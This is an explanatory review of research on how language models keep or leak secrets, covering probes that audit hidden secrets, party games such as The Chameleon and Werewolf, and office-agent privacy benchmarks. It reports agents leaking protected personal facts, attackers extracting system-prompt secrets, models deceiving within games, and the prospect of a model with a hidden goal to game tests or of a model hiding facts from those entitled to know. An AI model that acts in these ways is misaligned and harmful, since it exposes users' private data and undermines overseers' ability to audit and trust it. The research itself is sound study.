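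These models have only about a billion weights, and the researchers looked for each habit while the model was discussing something else. This is harder than finding *gold* in the internal activity of a model that is about to hint at it, but it's closer to what an auditor would face, because someone looking for an unknown secret doesn't know which questions would make the model use it.

A single word is also unusually easy to look for. The logit lens produces a ranked list of tokens, and Cywiński and colleagues chose secrets exactly one token long. No single token stands for a plan such as "do well on the tests until they stop checking". The encoded instructions were only a few words long, but the small auditor needed several stages to reconstruct them from readings at successive positions. The best internal method scored about 50 out of 100.

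Researchers can instead study secrets that they did not plant in a model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does this with Chinese models that censor certain subjects. The censorship is still trained, but the developers had no reason to make it easy to study.

### What a model's activity contains, what it says and what it does

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests how reliably an auditor who finds a word inside a model can conclude that the model knows the word and acts on it. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game: The Chameleon, a simplified poker, and repeated games in which two players each choose A or B.

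They used *linear probes*, which are simple calculations that estimate a hidden fact from a model's activity. A probe computes

estimate = softmax(W × h + b)

The formula resembles the logit lens, but the researchers fit W and b to many games in which they knew the answer, then tested the probe on new games. They recorded the model's activity just before it chose its move. Separately, they asked the model the same question in words, such as which card an opponent held.

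The probes did better than the models' own answers on four of the five questions, including the opponent's card, the opponent's strategy in the A-or-B games, and which player was the chameleon. The researchers conclude that the models' internal beliefs are more accurate than the ones they state. Some of the difference may be because each probe learned from hundreds or thousands of solved examples, while the model had to answer without any.

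The probes could answer some questions on which an equally simple calculation, using the visible rules and moves directly, did no better than chance. For those questions, the model itself must have done part of the inference.

The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the models' stated guesses were more accurate than the internal reading. Here the chameleon is trying to infer the word, not hide it. The reading was also cruder, because the possible words change from card to card and the researchers couldn't fit an ordinary probe. They instead measured how closely the activity matched the model's own representation of each of the 16 words. The result probably reflects the limits of that method more than what the chameleon had worked out, but it does show that an internal reading can miss something the model will readily say when asked.

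### Information that a model doesn't use

The models often failed to act on what the probes found. Suppose choice A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while choice B earns 3 and 7. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, choosing A earns an average of

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

and choosing B earns 4.2. For each of 1,000 such games, the researchers calculated what the model would have earned by always making the best choice for the strategy that the probe had decoded. This would have beaten the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The models also did worse than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates, so the problem isn't confined to information that only a probe can find.

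One cause is that Llama strongly preferred the letter A. When A was the better choice, it often gave A a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, it gave B a much lower probability. Swapping the order of the options didn't help, because Llama still preferred the letter A.

The researchers also pushed the models' activity towards a particular belief and checked whether their play changed to match. In the A-or-B games, play shifted in the intended direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In The Chameleon, pushing the activity towards a different secret word had no reliable effect. The direction of that push came from the same crude reading, so the lack of a reliable effect isn't good evidence that the models ignore the word.

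The researchers define "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can extract, and they stress that the definition doesn't assume the model uses it. In the October study of secrets, readings of the original Llama's activity helped the auditor slightly, even though Llama had not been trained to follow encoded instructions, because it can partly decode Base64 anyway. So finding the instruction inside a model doesn't show that the model is following it. There is separate evidence that the Taboo models use the secret word, since their hints are about it. An auditor who found a word or a goal in a model that showed no such behaviour would still have to establish whether it affected what the model did.

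Newer models seem better at acting on what they state. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of games with two choices, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lost the preference for one letter, and their stated beliefs were usually much more accurate. The researchers couldn't compare those beliefs with the models' internal activity because the companies don't give outside users access to it.

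## Whether game results predict how models treat real confidences

A furniture shop lets a chatbot read its order files. A customer's neighbour, who has agreed to let the delivery crew in, asks the chatbot when the sofa will arrive. The file contains the new date and a note that the delivery is late because the bank declined the customer's card. The chatbot should give the date without mentioning the declined card.

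A model working for a shop, like a player in Decrypto, has to be useful to a listener without telling them everything. But a model that gives away the word *violin* in a party game may still keep a real confidence, and one that plays discreetly may reveal it. How well a leak in a game predicts a leak in the shop depends on what caused it.

### Three causes of a leak

The model may be unable to hide the information. It may fail to work out what the listener can infer, or the information may appear in its writing despite an instruction to leave it out, as secret words did in Holtzman and West's stories. Alternatively, the model may be able to hide the information but tend to give the fullest, most helpful answer it can. Finally, the prompt may not have made hiding the information a goal. The models in SNEAK, for example, leaked a lot when they followed instructions that didn't mention an eavesdropper.

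Each cause needs a different remedy. If nobody told the chatbot that payment details are private, saying so in the prompt may be enough. If the chatbot tends to overexplain, that instruction may fail when the neighbour asks why the sofa is late. If it can't hide the information at all, the shop has to keep payment notes out of the text it is given.

To separate the causes, researchers could give a model the same file and the same question under four prompts:

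| Prompt | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|
| Plain | Answer questions about deliveries. |
| Rule | Answer questions about deliveries, but discuss payment only with the customer. |
| Rule and check | Follow the rule. Before replying, list what this person knows and what they could infer from your draft. |
| Hiding only | Reveal nothing about payment. Your reply doesn't have to be useful. |

If the rule stops the leaks, the plain prompt was the problem. If the leaks continue under the rule but stop when the reply no longer has to be useful, the model was probably putting helpfulness ahead of secrecy. Leaks that remain even then suggest the model can't hide the information. The check would identify a model that can work out what the neighbour will infer but does so only when asked.

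The researchers would also have to record whether the neighbour got the date, because a chatbot could avoid leaks by refusing every question. They would need a control file with no payment note, since a suspicious reader might guess at money trouble from any late delivery.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this comparison. In 160 workplace scenarios, such as planning layoffs, three to five copies of one model played different employees. Each had some facts to share and others to keep private, and could message everyone or only chosen colleagues. Every prompt listed the private facts, so hiding them was always part of the aim. With no further help, the rate of serious privacy violations ranged from 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick.

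In another version, a separate call to the same model before each turn produced notes on what the others knew and wanted, and on what might leak. With these notes, GPT-4o's violations fell from 9.2% to 1.9% and Llama's from 24.3% to 6.7%. Both models were therefore capable of avoiding most of their violations. They didn't just say less, since both also shared more of the facts they were supposed to share.

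Thinking about the other players seems to have helped GPT-4o most. Its violation rate fell to 2.7% when it kept running notes on the others' beliefs. A checklist that included a search for leaks (8.8%) and running notes on its own plans (7.1%) barely helped. GPT-5 did best with the checklist, which cut its rate from 8.1% to 3.8%. No version made hiding the only aim, so it's unclear how many of the remaining violations these models could have avoided.

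### Naming the word in the discussion

SocialGym (He et al.), a collection of 22 games ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves, gives a clearer example of a model that holds back a word and then says it a moment later. Ten models played each other in every role: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights.

In its version of The Chameleon, the players discuss the hints before they vote, which they couldn't do in Karabag and colleagues' study. One model played all four holders. Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word itself as their hint, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but once the discussion began, their holders named the word in 70% and 96% of games (19 and 26 of 27).

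Those figures include a few games in which another player had already given the word as a hint. Without those games, the rates are 68% for GPT-5-mini and 96% for GPT-4o. He and colleagues counted any mention of the word, but when they read 40 of these games, they found the holders had stated or confirmed it in 36.

In one game, GPT-5-mini's holders hinted at *rugby* with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One of them then gave the word away by explaining that the hints "all point to rugby". Caught chameleons guessed the word in 63% of games in which someone had named it, and in 15% of games in which nobody had.

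These two models can avoid saying a word, since they did so in every hint. In the discussion, they had to justify their suspicions, and the easiest way to show that a hint is odd is to compare it with the word. The prompt also didn't warn the holders that the chameleon reads the discussion, though they could have worked this out because the rules list the chameleon among the speakers and its messages appear in the transcript. Rerunning the game with a one-sentence warning would show how many of these leaks happened because the prompt lacked one.

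The results for Spyfall also count against a general inability to keep secrets. Everyone in Spyfall except the spy knows a location, and the spy tries to blend in. Six models named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games as non-spies, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o weren't among them. Excluding games in which the spy had named the location first lowers the range to 11% to 78%.

### Confidentiality in realistic settings

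A customer and the shop's accountant may both discuss the customer's declined card, so it isn't simply a secret. Many privacy researchers therefore use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a doctor, but not a bank's loan officer, to see.

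*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied this theory to testing chat models. Its test had four levels, the lowest dealing with a single type of information and the highest requiring the model to summarise a meeting and list what each person should do next. Models disclosed private information more often at the more realistic levels, in up to 57% of cases according to YS and colleagues. Those models are three years old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

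*MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes how later tests moved from asking models whether a disclosure is appropriate to watching what they do during a task. The largest recent example, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them use other programs, 936 office tasks in working copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and GPT-6 Astra included details of the candidate's background check in its message to the hiring manager.

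The agents completed at least 93% of the tasks but often leaked. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed on at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%. Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6% of tasks, when it ran in a different program, OpenClaw. When the researchers ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

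These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also wrote the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that the reader could follow without any other document. The agents never saw the list of facts they were supposed to protect. Both the wording of the instructions and the agents' tendency to be helpful could therefore have contributed to the leaks.

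Averaged over the 12 agents, credit-card details leaked 17% of the time and US social security numbers 29%, while booking details leaked 77% and personal preferences 85%. The agents mostly withheld card numbers without being told to, but they seem not to have identified a hotel booking as something to withhold. In Taboo or The Chameleon, the prompt states exactly what the secret is, so a game score can't show whether a model would identify a secret that nobody has labelled.

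Other studies point to similar gaps in judgment. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) shows leaks by three agents that use a computer on someone's behalf. It also shows Claude Opus 4.7 handling two of the same scenarios, about a login problem and a free calendar slot, without leaking, so those tasks didn't force the leaks. In the company workflows of *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), models leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. A chameleon has no rank, so the game can't show whether a model leaks more to superiors.

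Labelling information as secret doesn't always protect it either. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that most models give up a secret in their instructions when an attacker tries to extract it. In one exchange, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote out its secret code while explaining that it must never reveal the code in any form. GPT-5-mini made much the same mistake with the word *rugby*.

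### The same models in both kinds of test

SocialGym comes closest to a direct answer, because He and colleagues gave all ten of their models both games and privacy tests. They used the test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, as well as PrivacyLens, which they scored by asking the models whether sharing something would be acceptable.

Winning at games with hidden roles only weakly predicted how well models did on privacy tests, with a rank correlation of 0.32 for PrivacyLens and 0.09 for the other privacy test. Keeping the secret during play was a better predictor. Models that kept the word out of their Chameleon hints tended to do better on PrivacyLens (a correlation of 0.76), as did models that didn't reveal the location in Spyfall (0.65). Both measures correlated less strongly, at 0.34 to 0.51, with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so overall ability probably isn't the whole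 explanation.

With ten models, however, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. The Chameleon measure also covers only the hints, so GPT-4o gets a perfect score for secrecy even though the GPT-4o players who held the secret word named it in 26 of 27 discussions.

The models' PrivacyLens scores were close together, ranging from 89% to 99%. Qwen3-1.7B gave the word as a hint in every game but scored 94.4%, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's 94.6%, so a model can evidently answer questions about discretion correctly without being discreet. YS and colleagues note that PrivacyLens also has a version in which models carry out tasks, and that models that do well on the questions often still leak information there. A correlation between game results and leaks in that version would be better evidence about the furniture shop example.

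The other privacy test's correlations with secret keeping in the games depended on how the test was scored. They were initially −0.32 for The Chameleon and 0.09 for Spyfall, but the scoring counted an answer as a leak if it named the person whose secret was at stake. In 81% of its answers, Gemma3-27B named that person outside the reply it proposed, while introducing the reply or explaining how it protected the person. When He and colleagues scored only the reply, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73.

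### Results on the newest models

There seem to be no published results from Taboo, Decrypto, The Chameleon or SNEAK for models released since mid-2026. The five number-guessing games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026 are too few to make up for the missing results.

The large study closest to this question is *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It covers ten games and 39 models, including Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for matches between models. One game, Word Association, resembles Codenames, with two copies of one model on each team. Thirty-seven models played 9,612 games of it, but the ratings count only wins, and a model can win this kind of game without discretion.

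Seven of these models also appear in Guo and colleagues' office tasks, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives Elo ratings for all ten games combined. Models with two leak rates were run in two different programs.

| Model | Rating over ten games | Office tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 37% and 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 33% and 44% |
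| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 222 | 94% |
| Grok 4.6 | 192 | 87% and 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 134 | 49% |

The models' ranking by rating is almost unrelated to their ranking by discretion (the rank correlation is about 0.14). Claude Sonnet 5 was the weakest player but leaked far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second strongest. The weak correlation isn't surprising, since half of the ten games are board games such as chess and checkers. But a buyer shouldn't treat a model's place on a general games leaderboard as evidence that it will keep customers' details private.

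### Whether training on games carries over

If the games exercised a general skill of managing information, training on them should improve performance on other tasks too. Horst and colleagues tested this with Playpen, a training environment built on clembench, and presented the results at EMNLP 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, including Taboo, and tested it on new rounds of those games, on other games such as Codenames, and on standard benchmarks.

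One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate successful games by other models. The other, GRPO, had it play each game eight times against itself and reinforced whatever led to the higher scores. The first two rows of the table give clemscores, and the last two give benchmark scores.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Learning from own play |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rounds of the training games | 19.4 | 40.1 | 24.9 |
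| Other games | 24.6 | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| General questions | 41.9 | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| Following instructions | 76.9 | 67.3 | 76.7 |

Imitation made the model much better at the games it had practised and worse at nearly everything else in the table. Learning from its own play helped less with those games, but it also helped with other games and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

Much of that improvement on other games came from following the rules more often. The share of those games the model completed rose from 55% to 67%, and quality rose from 45 to 50. The clemscore is the product of the two, so if quality hadn't changed, it would still have risen to 30.4, a rise about 60% as large as the actual one. Finishing more games without an illegal move is useful, but it doesn't show that the model gives better hints.

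Horst and colleagues didn't test confidentiality. There's little reason to expect training on Taboo to improve it, because the game rewards the player who knows the secret for conveying it. A model that generalised from this might become more forthcoming, as Qwen3-4B did in The Chameleon after being rewarded for winning other games.

Advice doesn't carry over easily, even between similar games. In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolves against itself and wrote a strategy guide. With the guide, its werewolves won 67% of games instead of 37%. Similar guides for Spyfall and Resistance changed little, and a guide based on all three games did not clearly improve results on average. If lessons from Werewolves don't help in Spyfall, where players also hide a role in conversation, they may not help a model protect confidences in a recruiter's inbox.

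### Being able to hide something and choosing to

A model that plays a convincing werewolf can evidently mislead others, and some people will worry that it might also mislead its users.

The rules of Werewolf require deception. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the game as a safe place to study deception, since nobody gets hurt when a werewolf lies about its role. The models reasoned in private before they spoke, and their prompt told them to put the team's victory above their own survival. A werewolf that refused to mislead the villagers would have been disobeying its instructions. The language model that judged SocialGym's transcripts found almost no breaches of social rules, because it didn't count deception within a game as a breach.

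A game can show that a model can hide something, but not how often it would do so without permission. It can also understate the model's ability, because the model may be careless with a secret word like *rugby* when nothing depends on it, or may bluff less well than it could because its training discourages lying.

Recent results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show a large gap between what a model can do and what it usually does. In Zhang's role-play tests, it almost never let a character reveal something the character couldn't have overheard. In Guo and colleagues' office tasks, it shared protected facts 94% of the time. The tests differ in many ways, but a model that can track what a character knows probably has much of the ability it needs to keep a background check out of an email. It doesn't seem to use that ability when the instructions ask for a thorough briefing.

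It also matters whom the model hides the information from. The furniture shop wants its chatbot to hide the declined card from the neighbour, but not to hide a mistake in the order from the shop. Skill at concealment would help with both. Researchers could test when a model tends to conceal things by giving it the same fact and the same listener twice, once as a game and once as a job, and including cases in which the listener has a right to be told. A model that hides the fact only in the game is following the rules, but one that also hides it from someone entitled to know has a problem that Chameleon scores would not reveal.
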